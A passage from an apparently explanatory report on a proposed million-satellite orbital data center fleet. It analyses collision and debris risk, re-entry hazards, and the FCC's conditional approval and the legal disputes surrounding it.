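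Smaller pieces can disable a satellite without shattering it. According to a count Marcy cites, more than a million fragments between 1 and 10 centimeters across are already in low Earth orbit, and most are too small to track. If they were spread evenly through the region up to 2,000 kilometers, one would hit a surface of 1,000 square meters about every four years. A five-gigawatt structure with 15 square kilometers of panels would be hit about ten times a day.

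### How satellites dodge

Ground radars track objects larger than about 10 centimeters. Operators also upload predictions of where their own satellites will be, with an estimate of the error, to a US military website called Space-Track.org. A US military unit compares all these paths every eight hours and warns operators of close passes. Software then projects both paths to the moment of closest approach and calculates the probability of a collision. At many organizations, analysts on call around the clock decide whether to move the satellite, according to *Collision avoidance*, a web page of the German space agency DLR. SpaceX leaves that decision to software.

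SpaceX (2026) told the FCC in July that its satellites move when the chance of a collision exceeds 3 in 10 million. The industry standard threshold is 1 in 10,000. Starlink satellites made 207,152 avoidance maneuvers between December 2025 and May 2026, 39 percent more than in the previous six months. The first generation made 65,137 of these and the second generation made 142,015. Pultarova (2026), in *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*, puts the total for the year at more than 355,000, over three times as many as in 2024.

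The ten objects that Starlink satellites dodged most often all belonged to other operators. Starlink satellites made 1,809 maneuvers to avoid the first on the list, which belonged to Zhejiang Lab and the Chinese company Guoxing. The two are partners in the Three-Body Computing Constellation, so the satellite was probably one of the first orbital data centers.

In 22 cases, a Starlink satellite failed to reduce the risk as intended. Most involved an object whose path was poorly known, such as a newly launched satellite or an old one that radar tracks badly. Three happened because Space-Track.org was down. None led to a collision, but they show how much the system depends on good data from others. SpaceX complains that Chinese and Russian operators often don't share their satellites' paths or contact details.

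Better data would also prevent needless maneuvers. Tommaso Sgobba, who directs an international association for space safety, told Pultarova that satellites are "frequently dodging ghosts" because nobody can predict air drag accurately. Each maneuver uses fuel and makes the satellite's position less certain for a while.

Some risk of collision remains even after a successful avoidance maneuver. Hugh Lewis, the Birmingham professor, puts it at about one in a million per maneuver and expects Starlink to pass a million maneuvers as early as June 2027. At that rate, a million maneuvers would mean one expected collision. His per-maneuver estimate looks high for Starlink, whose satellites move whenever the risk exceeds 3 in 10 million. If each maneuver left a risk of 3 in 10 million, a million of them would carry a 26 percent chance of at least one collision (1 − e⁻⁰·³). Close passes with a risk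 too low to trigger a maneuver would add to that chance.

### If the dodging stopped

A severe solar storm or a software failure could leave operators unable to steer. Thiele, Heiland and colleagues (2025), in *An Orbital House of Cards*, propose a measure of that danger called the CRASH Clock. It gives the average time until two tracked objects would come close enough to collide if all maneuvers stopped. Within each thin layer of space, the expected number of such encounters per second between satellites is

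½ × n² × A × v × V,

where n is the number of satellites per cubic kilometer, A is the area within which two of them could touch, v is their relative speed and V is the volume of the layer. The full calculation adds debris and old rocket stages, sums over all the layers and takes the inverse.

The latest published value is 2.5 days, for 4 May 2026. Most of the earlier values in the table come from the Outer Space Institute's *CRASH Clock* page. The last column gives the chance of at least one potential collision within 24 hours of losing control.

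| Date | CRASH Clock | Chance within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | 164 days | 0.6% |
| January 2020 | 102 days | 1% |
| January 2022 | 26 days | 4% |
| January 2024 | 6.8 days | 14% |
| June 2025 | 5.5 days | 17% |
| May 2026 | 2.5 days | 33% |

The clock treats any pass within 10 meters between two satellites as a potential collision, though many pairs would miss at that distance. With a limit of 4.8 meters, the June 2025 value is 23 days instead of 5.5, but that is still down from 701 days in 2018. Thiele and colleagues also simulated actual orbits, and the rate of close passes agreed with the formula to within a factor of two.

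A complete loss of control is unlikely, but a partial one has happened. During a solar storm in May 2024, nearly half of all active satellites in low Earth orbit maneuvered within three days to offset extra drag. The unpredictable drag and the many maneuvers made collisions very hard to forecast. The clock shows how little time operators would have to recover from a worse loss of control. It does not predict runaway debris. Thiele and colleagues compare a major collision to the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, after which shipping continued, rather than to a sudden end of spaceflight.

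### A million satellites

The same method gives a rough estimate for Starmind. For a single unsteered satellite,

collisions per year = density × cross-section × relative speed × seconds in a year.

The region between 500 and 1,000 kilometers has a volume of about 3.2 × 10¹¹ cubic kilometers, so a million satellites would have an average density of 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ per cubic kilometer. With a cross-section of 1,000 square meters (0.001 square kilometers) and a relative speed of 10 kilometers per second, each satellite would have 3.1 × 10⁻⁸ collisions per second, or about one a year.

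If 1 percent of the fleet were dead, each of the 10,000 dead satellites would hit another dead one about once a century. Since each collision involves two satellites, there would be about 50 collisions a year. The next table repeats the calculation for smaller fleets. Because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of satellites, a fleet one twentieth the size would have one four-hundredth as many collisions.

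| Satellites at 500–1,000 km | An unsteered satellite is hit | Time between collisions if nobody steered | Collisions among dead satellites, if 1% are dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | every 20 years | 7 hours | one every 8 years |
| 190,000 | every 5 years | 30 minutes | about 2 a year |
| 1,000,000 | every year | 1 minute | 50 a year |

The collision cross-section is uncertain. A common formula for two objects, (√A₁ + √A₂)², gives 4,000 square meters for two satellites of 1,000 square meters each, which would quadruple every rate. But a flat satellite that tumbles presents half its area on average, so the true figure is probably between 1,000 and 4,000 square meters.

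All of this assumes that the orbits point in random directions, but satellites in a dawn-dusk ring would travel in the same direction. When two paths cross at an angle θ, the relative speed is 2 × v × sin(θ/2), where v is the orbital speed of about 7.5 kilometers per second. At an angle of one degree, satellites meet at 130 meters per second. But lining up the orbits packs the satellites into a narrower band, which largely cancels the benefit of the lower speed. For two unsteered satellites at the same height, the collision rate is proportional to 1 / cos(θ/2), so the rate in a single ring is about half the average for random orbits.

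Unsteered satellites in two rings at the same height would collide three to four times as often as they would on random orbits. Because sun-synchronous orbits tilt past the poles, satellites in one ring must fly north on the morning side of Earth and those in the other on the evening side. Where the rings cross, satellites would meet almost head-on at nearly 15 kilometers per second.

Operators can reduce collisions within a fleet mainly by controlling the satellites' height and timing. They can give each group its own narrow shell, a few kilometers from the next, and space the satellites so that they reach crossing points at different moments. If every satellite kept its place, none would collide with another in the fleet. But a dead satellite drifts out of its slot and slowly sinks through the shells below, so the collision estimate that assumes random positions suits dead satellites much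 better than working ones.

Working satellites would have to maneuver to avoid dead ones. With 10,000 dead satellites in the region, each working satellite would pass within a kilometer of a dead one about 31 times a year. A million working satellites would make 31 million of these close passes a year, nearly 90 times the number of maneuvers Starlink made last year.

### How debris can multiply

According to Universe Monitor's *A new CRASH Clock measures the chance of satellite collisions*, a collision produces a cloud of fragments that soon stretches into a thick ring around Earth. Every satellite at that height then has to pass through this ring. Lewis and Kessler examined four satellites that broke up in orbit and two that researchers shattered in ground tests. In the median case, 112 of the fragments were heavy enough to destroy another satellite of the same mass.

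Runaway debris, or the Kessler syndrome, occurs if the fragments of a destroyed satellite go on to destroy, on average, more than one other satellite before they fall out of orbit. It is named after Donald Kessler. To prevent it, each fragment's chance of destroying a satellite must stay below about 1 in 112. Fragments at higher altitudes have longer to hit something because the air thins quickly with height, so they stay in orbit longer.

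| Height | Event | What happened to the object or fragments |
|---|---|---|
| 462 km | A Starlink failed in June 2026 | SpaceX expects it to fall in about 10 months |
| 525 km | US weapon test, 1985 | All 285 tracked fragments fell within about 15 years |
| 780 km | Iridium–Cosmos collision, 2009 | More than 2,000 tracked fragments, many lasting decades or centuries |
| 860 km | Chinese weapon test, 2007 | More than 3,000 tracked fragments, many lasting decades or centuries |

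The bottom of Starmind's altitude range is close to the height of the 1985 test, and the top is well above the height of the Chinese test.

By the estimate above, a fragment in a full-size Starmind would hit a satellite about once a year if none of them dodged. With every working satellite dodging perfectly and only dead ones being hit, fragments that last 15 years would multiply if more than about 0.06 percent of the fleet was dead. For fragments that last a century, the limit would be about 0.009 percent, or 90 satellites in a million. These limits are too strict, because a fragment that strikes an outer panel may only punch a hole in it. If one hit in ten shattered the satellite, the limits would rise to about 0.6 and 0.09 percent, and a fleet with 1 percent of its satellites dead would still exceed both.

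More careful models also predict problems at these heights. Lewis and Kessler found that the objects in orbit in March 2025 already exceeded the runaway threshold at nearly all heights between 520 and 1,000 kilometers. Their model assumed that satellites cannot maneuver to avoid collisions, and Lewis later said the result was probably too pessimistic. In the 2026 paper, Lewis lets satellites maneuver and retire at the end of their lives, and treats each constellation as if nothing else were in orbit.

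Starmind at full size still exceeds the runaway threshold, whether its satellites are no larger than a 575-kilogram Starlink or match SpaceX's figures of three tons and 800 square meters. This holds whether SpaceX steers old satellites all the way down or leaves them to fall within five years, as FCC rules allow.

The results for the other proposed fleets depend more on the details:

- Cowboy Space's 20,000 satellites would be safe from a runaway at 700 kilometers if they were as small as Amazon's internet satellites, for which the limit is about 40,000. With satellites the size of a Starlink, the limit falls to about 17,000.
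- Starcloud's 88,000 would stay below the threshold with satellites like its 50-kilogram prototype, but not with satellites the size of a Starlink.
- Blue Origin's fleet would exceed it at 1,800 kilometers, where the limit is less than one satellite, because there is almost no air to remove fragments.

All three companies plan satellites far larger than a Starlink, so the second figure for Cowboy Space is the more realistic one. By that figure, tens of thousands of data centers could be too many at 700 kilometers.

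In Lewis's model, "runaway" means that the amount of debris grows without limit over an infinite time. A real cascade would take decades to centuries, so operators could notice the trend and launch fewer satellites. By then, though, the higher orbits would contain fragments that nobody can remove.

### The operators' reply

SpaceX argues that its record shows a large fleet can be safe. It releases new satellites at about 300 kilometers, so any that don't work soon fall out of orbit. It retires satellites when it forecasts a growing risk of failure, rather than waiting for them to break. In the six months to May it brought down 260, according to Engadget's *Don't lose sleep over reports of 260 Starlink satellites deorbiting*. Lewis says that SpaceX is "doing an excellent job" of managing traffic.

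SpaceX's satellite failure rate is low, at about 0.07 percent a year. Between December and late June, the company reported four satellites, out of more than 10,000, that it could no longer steer or dispose of. One of the four had burned up by the time of the report.

The same rate would leave Starmind with about 700 new dead satellites a year. At Starlink's altitudes, most would fall within a year or so, and the number in orbit would stay in the hundreds. Near 800 or 1,000 kilometers, they could remain for decades. If none fell, the total would reach 10,000, the 1 percent in the earlier estimate, after about 14 years. Untracked debris could add more. A million satellites of 1,000 square meters each would take about 250,000 hits a year from fragments between 1 and 10 centimeters. If one hit in a hundred disabled a satellite, another 2,500 would fail each year.

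SpaceX's organized shells do more to prevent collisions within its own fleet than collisions with other fleets. Lewis told Pultarova that the only safe way to run several constellations is to keep their orbits from crossing. Orbital data center companies all want the same sunlit orbits, so their fleets are likely to overlap. Separating them would also favor the first company to arrive, because "nobody else can use" an altitude that one fleet has filled.

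The simplest remedy is to fly the satellites lower. Below about 550 kilometers, drag clears failed satellites and most fragments within years, so Starlink's record there is a poor guide to the higher orbits. The FCC has deferred its decision on debris above 600 kilometers. But lower orbits have less room, and the thicker air would create more drag on satellites with such large panels, which would then need more fuel to stay up.

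### Disposing of old satellites

An operator can dispose of a satellite by bringing it down to burn up, pushing it into a higher parking orbit or sending it away from Earth into an orbit around the Sun. Operators already use parking orbits for geostationary satellites, which orbit about 36,000 kilometers up. Either of the last two options would keep a data center's metal out of the atmosphere, where burning satellites may harm the ozone layer.

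The table compares the propellant needed to move a satellite from a height of 800 kilometers, assuming an ion engine that expels propellant at 25 kilometers per second. Such an engine pushes gently for months. To move a satellite between two circular orbits, it has to change the satellite's speed by the difference between the two orbital speeds.

| Destination | Change of speed | Propellant, as share of starting mass | Result |
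|---|---|---|---|
| Down to 300 km | 0.27 km/s | 1% | Drag soon finishes the job |
| Up to 2,000 km | 0.55 km/s | 2% | Stays for thousands of years |
| Orbit around the Sun | 7.5 km/s | 26% | Leaves Earth's neighborhood |

Parking retired satellites is cheap, but it moves the collision risk to another orbit. For a fleet as large as Starmind, it would be the worst of the three choices. At full size, Starmind would add two million retired satellites to the parking region in a decade. They could not avoid collisions once their fuel ran out, and atmospheric drag would never clear the fragments.

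Moving the satellites into orbit around the Sun would remove the danger almost completely. But each satellite would weigh about a third more at launch, so SpaceX would need about a third more launches, which would cause more launch pollution. A satellite whose engine had failed also could not reach that orbit.

Burning up satellites in the atmosphere remains the most practical way to dispose of them, and steering a satellite all the way down is safer than abandoning it in a decaying orbit. Longer-lasting satellites would also help, because fewer would be on their way up or down. In Lewis's model, the small Telesat Lightspeed constellation dropped below both of its debris thresholds when the satellites lasted eight years instead of five.

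### Pieces that reach the ground

Dense parts made of metals with high melting points, such as titanium and steel, can survive re-entry. SpaceX says its Starlink satellites burn up so thoroughly that they pose "no calculable risk to life on the ground", and that it also aims them at unpopulated regions.

That claim covers satellites of about half a ton. A data center would be four to five times as heavy and have different parts, so SpaceX would have to show that it burns up as completely. The usual US limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a re-entering satellite injures or kills someone. This limit was reasonable when few satellites came down each year. With 200,000 re-entries a year, satellites that only just met it would cause about 20 casualties a year. To keep the average below one casualty per decade, the risk from each re-entry would have to be less than 1 in 2 million.

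Steering old satellites toward empty ocean would greatly reduce the risk, but only for satellites that still respond to commands. At Starlink's failure rate, about 700 satellites a year would eventually come down wherever drag took them. Even if each carried the full 1 in 10,000 risk of causing a casualty, they would cause about one every 14 years.

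## Who may decide, and what the US regulator approved

The Liability Convention of 1972 makes the country that launches a satellite pay for any damage the satellite does on the ground, even if nobody made a mistake. The United States would therefore owe compensation if part of a Starmind satellite fell on a house in another country. The convention defines damage as death, injury, harm to health or loss of property, so a stargazer has no claim for a spoiled view, and an observatory would struggle to claim for spoiled images.

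### Treaties, radio frequencies and licenses

The convention builds on the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Article VI of the treaty makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space and requires it to authorize and supervise them. Each state decides how strictly to do this.

Article IX is the part of the Outer Space Treaty that comes closest to protecting the night sky. It requires states to act with "due regard" for one another's interests, and a state that expects another's project to interfere with its own exploration or use of space may request consultations. Chile, which hosts the Very Large Telescope and the Rubin Observatory, could argue that astronomy is a form of space exploration, though lawyers disagree about whether observing from the ground counts. Even if it does, Article IX would let Chile request consultations but not stop the launches.

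The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, coordinates radio frequencies and the orbits in which satellites use them. National regulators file plans on behalf of their companies, and later systems generally have to work around those already on the ITU's register. The ITU reserves some frequencies for astronomy, which gives radio telescopes a legal claim to protection from interference. Optical telescopes have no such claim because the ITU's rules cover only radio waves, defined as those below 3,000 gigahertz, and visible light begins at about 400,000 gigahertz.

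In the United States, the FCC licenses the radio links of commercial satellites, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses launches and re-entries. Foreign operators also need the FCC's permission to serve American customers or use American ground stations. Randolph (2026) writes in *U.S. approval of giant ‘space mirror’ satellite alarms astronomers* that the rest of the world follows the FCC's lead on commercial satellites. According to *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*, five of the nine companies that the Secure World Foundation lists as planning orbital data centers are American.

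Neither agency limits how bright a satellite may be. One US law does restrict what people can see in orbit. It bars the FAA from licensing the launch of an advertisement that a person could recognize from the ground without a telescope, but a bright satellite that carries no advertising is legal.

The FCC has less authority over Starmind than over Starlink, because Starmind's main links are lasers and the agency licenses only radio. SpaceX needed FCC approval because the satellites will carry backup radios. An operator using only lasers might need no FCC license at all, and no other US agency has clear authority to approve what such a satellite does in orbit. Mondaq's *Bringing Order to Orbit*, a legal analysis, notes that orbital data centers raise questions about the extent of the FCC's authority. An executive order directed the Department of Commerce to evaluate ways to regulate new kinds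 of space activity. Congress has tried for nearly a decade to pass a comprehensive commercial space law.

### What the FCC granted

In an order of 25 November (DA 26-1273), the FCC granted the application in part and deferred it in part, with conditions, according to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026). "DA" marks a decision made by the agency's staff under delegated authority, without a vote of the commissioners.

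SpaceX may operate up to a million satellites in six altitude bands between 500 and 1,002 kilometers, though its application originally extended to 2,000 kilometers. The lower ceiling helps stargazers a little. At the equator at an equinox, a satellite overhead at 2,000 kilometers stays sunlit for about two hours and 40 minutes after sunset, compared with two hours at 1,002.

CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX's Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* reports that SpaceX may transmit to the ground at 18.8–19.3 gigahertz and receive at 28.6–29.1 gigahertz, but only to monitor and steer its satellites, and only as a backup or in an emergency. It must coordinate with current and future satellite operators in those bands, and it can't claim protection if they interfere with its signals. If its own signals cause documented harmful interference, it must stop transmitting them immediately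 until it fixes the problem. SpaceX had requested a downlink band twice as wide, 18.3–19.3 gigahertz, according to the FCC notice that opened the application for comment in February.

The license lasts 15 years from the day SpaceX certifies that its first satellite works. If that happens in 2027, as the company plans, the license will run out in 2042, only two years after the deadline for the full fleet. SpaceX would then need a renewal, and the FCC could add conditions to it.

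| Deadline | Satellites in operation | Average pace needed since the previous deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 25 November 2033 | 1 | |
| 25 November 2035 | 100,000 | 50,000 a year |
| 25 November 2038 | 500,000 | 133,000 a year |
| 25 November 2040 | 1,000,000 | 250,000 a year |

The rates in the last column don't include replacements for worn-out satellites. The FCC sets deadlines like these so that a company can't hold frequencies that others want without using them. Its older rules gave operators six years to launch half of a constellation and nine to finish it, so SpaceX has much longer than usual.

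The intervals match a schedule that ITU members adopted in 2019 to discourage companies from registering fleets they had no intention of building. Under the ITU's version, an operator that misses a deadline has its registration cut to a multiple of the satellites it has in orbit at that point, which is ten times the number at the 10 percent deadline, twice the number at the 50 percent deadline, and the actual number at the last one. If Starmind had 52,000 satellites at the end of 2035, in line with the growth of SpaceX's past launches, the ITU rule would still let it keep 520,000 registered, so missing the early deadlines would do little to shrink the fleet.

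### What the FCC put off

For the four of six altitude bands above 600 kilometers, SpaceX still has to give the FCC a plan for what happens to its satellites after they stop working, according to GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026). SatNews (2026) reports that in January the FCC approved more Starlink satellites but deferred a decision on another 14,988 because they would fly above 600 kilometers.

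The FCC also deferred SpaceX's request for an exemption from the agency's disposal rule, which since 2022 has required operators to bring satellites down from low Earth orbit within five years after their missions end. SpaceX wants permission to dispose of some satellites without burning them up in the atmosphere, which would mean parking them in a higher orbit or sending them away from Earth.

Both ways of disposing of the satellites affect the environment. Burning them up in the atmosphere adds metal above the ozone layer, and parking them leaves them in orbit for thousands of years. The US regulator will have to choose between the two, even though it says environmental effects are outside its jurisdiction.

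The decision on debris could also help the night sky more than anything else in the order. If the FCC rejected the four higher bands on safety grounds, SpaceX would have to stay below 600 kilometers, as astronomers recommend, or apply again. But the lower bands have less room, so a ban on the higher orbits would work well only if the fleet were smaller.

### The objections and the FCC's answer

Amazon's satellite subsidiary Kuiper Systems, the satellite internet company Viasat, and the American Astronomical Society opposed the application. EconoTimes lists their concerns as debris, collisions and possible effects on astronomy, and CircleID adds radio interference. Amazon and Viasat run their own satellites, so they have both a commercial and a technical interest in restricting SpaceX.

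In its petition, the American Astronomical Society mainly argued that the satellites would significantly harm observatories that the federal government funds and operates, wasting the taxpayer money spent on them. One example is the Rubin Observatory, which the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy paid for.

The Secure World Foundation was less adversarial. In its comments of 6 March, *SWF Filing* (2026), it thanked the FCC for consulting the public. It has called for a "robust technical review" of launches, re-entries and the combined effect of several fleets on the night sky, as well as radio interference.

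The radio conditions in the order address much of what Amazon and Viasat could object to. The FCC replied that any effects on astronomy and the environment were outside its jurisdiction. Astronomy's *FCC approves Reflect Orbital filing for mirror in space* (2026) reports that the FCC had taken the same position on 9 July, when it approved a test satellite with an 18-meter mirror for Reflect Orbital. The FCC had received more than 1,800 public comments raising concerns about that project.

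According to the American Institute of Physics, the astronomical society warned at the time that this reasoning would also prevent the FCC from considering a fleet of 50,000 mirrors. Less than five months later, the FCC applied the same reasoning to a million data centers.

A reasonable legal argument supports the FCC's position. Congress created the agency to regulate communications, and the Communications Act does not mention reflected sunlight. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. If the FCC set a brightness limit, a satellite company could sue and might well win. The FCC also employs radio engineers and has little expertise in astronomy.

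But the FCC already regulates things other than radio. It has had rules on orbital debris since 2004, based on its duty to grant licenses only in the public interest. When it approved 7,500 second-generation Starlinks in December 2022, it required SpaceX to coordinate with the National Science Foundation on optical astronomy and to report each year on what it had done to reduce the satellites' effects. Even Reflect Orbital's license includes a commitment to coordinate with NASA and the National Science Foundation, as AIP notes. A similar condition on Starmind would have had precedents.

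The FCC's account of the benefits is even harder to reconcile with its position. *SpaceX “Starmind” Constellation* (David, 2026) quotes the agency's finding that the project serves the public interest because it "advances American leadership in space and artificial intelligence". The FCC also expects Starmind to attract investment. Neither benefit has much to do with radio frequencies. If the FCC can count the gains to the AI industry, it is hard to see why it can't count the losses to astronomy. It could have acknowledged those losses and concluded that the gains were larger, but it would have had to compare the two publicly.

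The order fits the agency's wider policy. In March 2026, the FCC proposed finding more spectrum for unconventional space projects. In *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr*, Carr (2026) cites the SpaceX, Starcloud and Blue Origin data centers as examples of the "new types of applications" reaching FCC staff. The FCC has since voted to replace its satellite licensing rules, and a statement on the vote calls for rules that let companies operate "hundreds of thousands of satellites".

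Under the new rules, the FCC will use clear criteria to decide whether an application serves the public interest, and will look more closely only in exceptional circumstances. Operators will also have to share tracking data with one another, which should prevent some of the needless or failed avoidance maneuvers that SpaceX blames on poor information. The FCC says it will decide on the other orbital data center proposals "expeditiously". Unless it changes its position on jurisdiction, those companies can expect the same answer about the night sky.

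### The dispute over environmental review

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1970 requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions before making them. For decades, the FCC has exempted nearly all of its licenses from this requirement, reasoning that they normally have no significant effect. In 2022, the Government Accountability Office recommended that the FCC re-examine whether this was true of large constellations.

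Environmental groups raised the issue early in the Starmind case. In March, Whitehouse, Fitzgerland and Bear (2026) wrote to the FCC in *Comment* about how NEPA applies to the application. Dinah Bear is a former general counsel of the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA. In July, the coalition that includes DarkSky International filed its petition to pause licensing.

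The FCC instead voted to exempt satellite licensing from environmental reviews under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). SatNews' *FCC Votes to Exempt Satellite Licensing from NEPA Environmental Reviews* (2026) reported the vote on 1 October. The idea predates the coalition's petition, since the American Astronomical Society had commented on a proposed exemption in September 2025. But the FCC voted while SpaceX's application was pending, and it approved the application eight weeks later without an environmental review, as Common Dreams' *Environmental Advocates, Astronomers Denounce FCC Approval* (2026) reports.

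Case law gives the FCC some support. In 2004, the Supreme Court ruled that an agency need not study effects it has no power to prevent. If the FCC can't take brightness or ozone loss into account, a study of them would not help it decide. In 2024, a federal appeals court rejected DarkSky's challenge to the 7,500 Starlink satellites and accepted the FCC's decision not to assess their environmental effects. In 2025, the Supreme Court told judges to defer to agencies on how far an environmental review should reach.

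The environmental groups can answer that the FCC has the power to prevent these effects. Starmind can't fly as designed without a license, and the agency can refuse one or attach conditions to it. The 2024 ruling also concerned a fleet less than a hundredth the size of Starmind, whose license included a condition on astronomy.

Another possible defense is that, since 2023, NEPA has not covered decisions whose effects lie entirely outside US jurisdiction. The FCC has asked whether this exclusion applies to satellites. The defense is weak because some of the effects would occur within the US. People in Arizona would see the satellites, rockets would launch them from Texas and Florida, and some of the satellites would burn up over American territory.

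The groups have the better case on the merits, because the expected effects are large, partly domestic and within the FCC's power to limit. It is much less certain that they would win in court. Even a victory would not stop Starmind, since NEPA requires an agency to study the consequences of a decision but does not require it to reach a particular decision.

The main drawback of a review would be delay. The 2023 amendments generally allow agencies two years for a full environmental impact statement, while the order gives SpaceX seven years to put its first satellite into operation. SpaceX wants to launch much sooner, but the FCC could have licensed a small test fleet during the review.

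### Reactions and possible appeals

PBS News' *FCC says SpaceX can deploy 1 million satellites for data centers* (2026) reports skepticism and alarm among scientists. The American Astronomical Society said it was "disheartened and dismayed" by the decision. *FCC approves 1 million data centers in space* (Brogan, 2026) quotes the society as "gravely concerned about the future of federally funded astronomical research". Earthjustice accused the FCC of failing to consider the environmental consequences, according to Grossman. Musk wrote on X that Starmind would be a "great asset to America and the world".

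The astronomers disagree somewhat about who should act. The American society wants the FCC to weigh the effects on optical and infrared telescopes, because no other licensing agency can. In a statement on 2 December, ESO's director general, Andreas Kaufer, instead called for "international mechanisms" to assess projects whose effects cross borders. ESO had already sent the FCC its technical study, in collaboration with Britain's Royal Astronomical Society and the International Astronomical Union.

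The American proposal would be quicker to carry out, because the FCC already exists and could start with the next application. It would not apply to a Chinese fleet that served no American customers. An international body could cover everyone, but governments would first have to create one or give an existing body new powers.

Because FCC staff issued the order, opponents generally have 30 days, until about the end of December, to ask the full commission to review it. They can go to court only after the commission has ruled. In August, SatNews' *DarkSky International Petitions Full FCC to Overturn Approval* (2026) reported that DarkSky had asked the full commission to overturn the Reflect Orbital approval. In its December statement, ESO criticizes the Starmind order but does not announce a challenge.

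An appeal to the commission would be unlikely to succeed, since its chairman, Brendan Carr, announced the approval himself and called it historic. The commission has no fixed deadline for answering, and SpaceX can normally keep using its license in the meantime. An astronomer or a dark-sky group would be better placed to sue than a competitor. In 2022, a federal appeals court rejected Viasat's environmental challenge to an earlier Starlink approval because Viasat's real injury was commercial competition.

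### The order and the ICEF report's advice

The ICEF report came out about ten days before the FCC's decision, too late to influence a record that had been building since February. The table compares the report's warnings, and Sandalow's remarks about them, with the terms of the order.

| ICEF's advice or concern | What the order does |
|---|---|
| Wait until the risks are "better understood and well managed" | Authorizes up to a million satellites, with some disposal questions still open |
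| Deploy "slowly and with care" (Sandalow) | Sets a minimum pace through its deadlines |
| Night sky and astronomy | Treats the effects as outside the FCC's jurisdiction |
| Collisions and debris | Requires a further debris plan above 600 km |
| Ozone, soot and greenhouse gases | Treats the effects as outside the FCC's jurisdiction |

The two agree most about debris, where the FCC accepts that it has a role and has withheld part of its approval. They disagree most about pace, because the FCC's deadlines encourage fast deployment. SpaceX must be operating 100,000 satellites by November 2035, which is about the most that Hainaut thinks telescopes could cope with from all operators.

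The FCC could have compromised by making SpaceX's promise of a gradual start binding, for example by capping the fleet at 10,000 satellites until SpaceX had shown that they could avoid collisions and that it could dispose of them reliably. The FCC's existing authority over debris would have allowed such a cap, and astronomers could have used the pause to measure how bright the satellites were. The FCC can still impose something similar when it rules on the orbits above 600 kilometers.

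### Brightness rules elsewhere

The European Commission has gone further than the FCC. Its proposed EU Space Act, published in June 2025, would require satellite operators to limit light and radio pollution. The law would apply to foreign companies that provide space services in the European Union, and the US government has objected to the burden on American companies. Most of the rules would take effect in 2030, three years before Starmind's first deadline. Whether the law would apply to Starmind could depend on whether lawmakers count computing in orbit as a space service.

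The American Astronomical Society commented on the European proposal in the summer of 2025, and members of its satellite committee responded to a Canadian consultation on satellite licensing. A United Nations committee on the peaceful uses of outer space has put dark and quiet skies on its agenda through 2029. It works by consensus, so the United States or China could block any binding limit.

Individual countries may have more influence than they have used so far. Starmind would send its results to the ground through Starlink, and SpaceX needs permission to use radio frequencies in every country where Starlink has customers or ground stations. A government could make that permission depend on how bright SpaceX's satellites are, much as the FCC sets terms for foreign operators that want to enter the American market. A small country that tried this might lose its Starlink service, but SpaceX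 would find it much harder to give up the European Union, Brazil or India.
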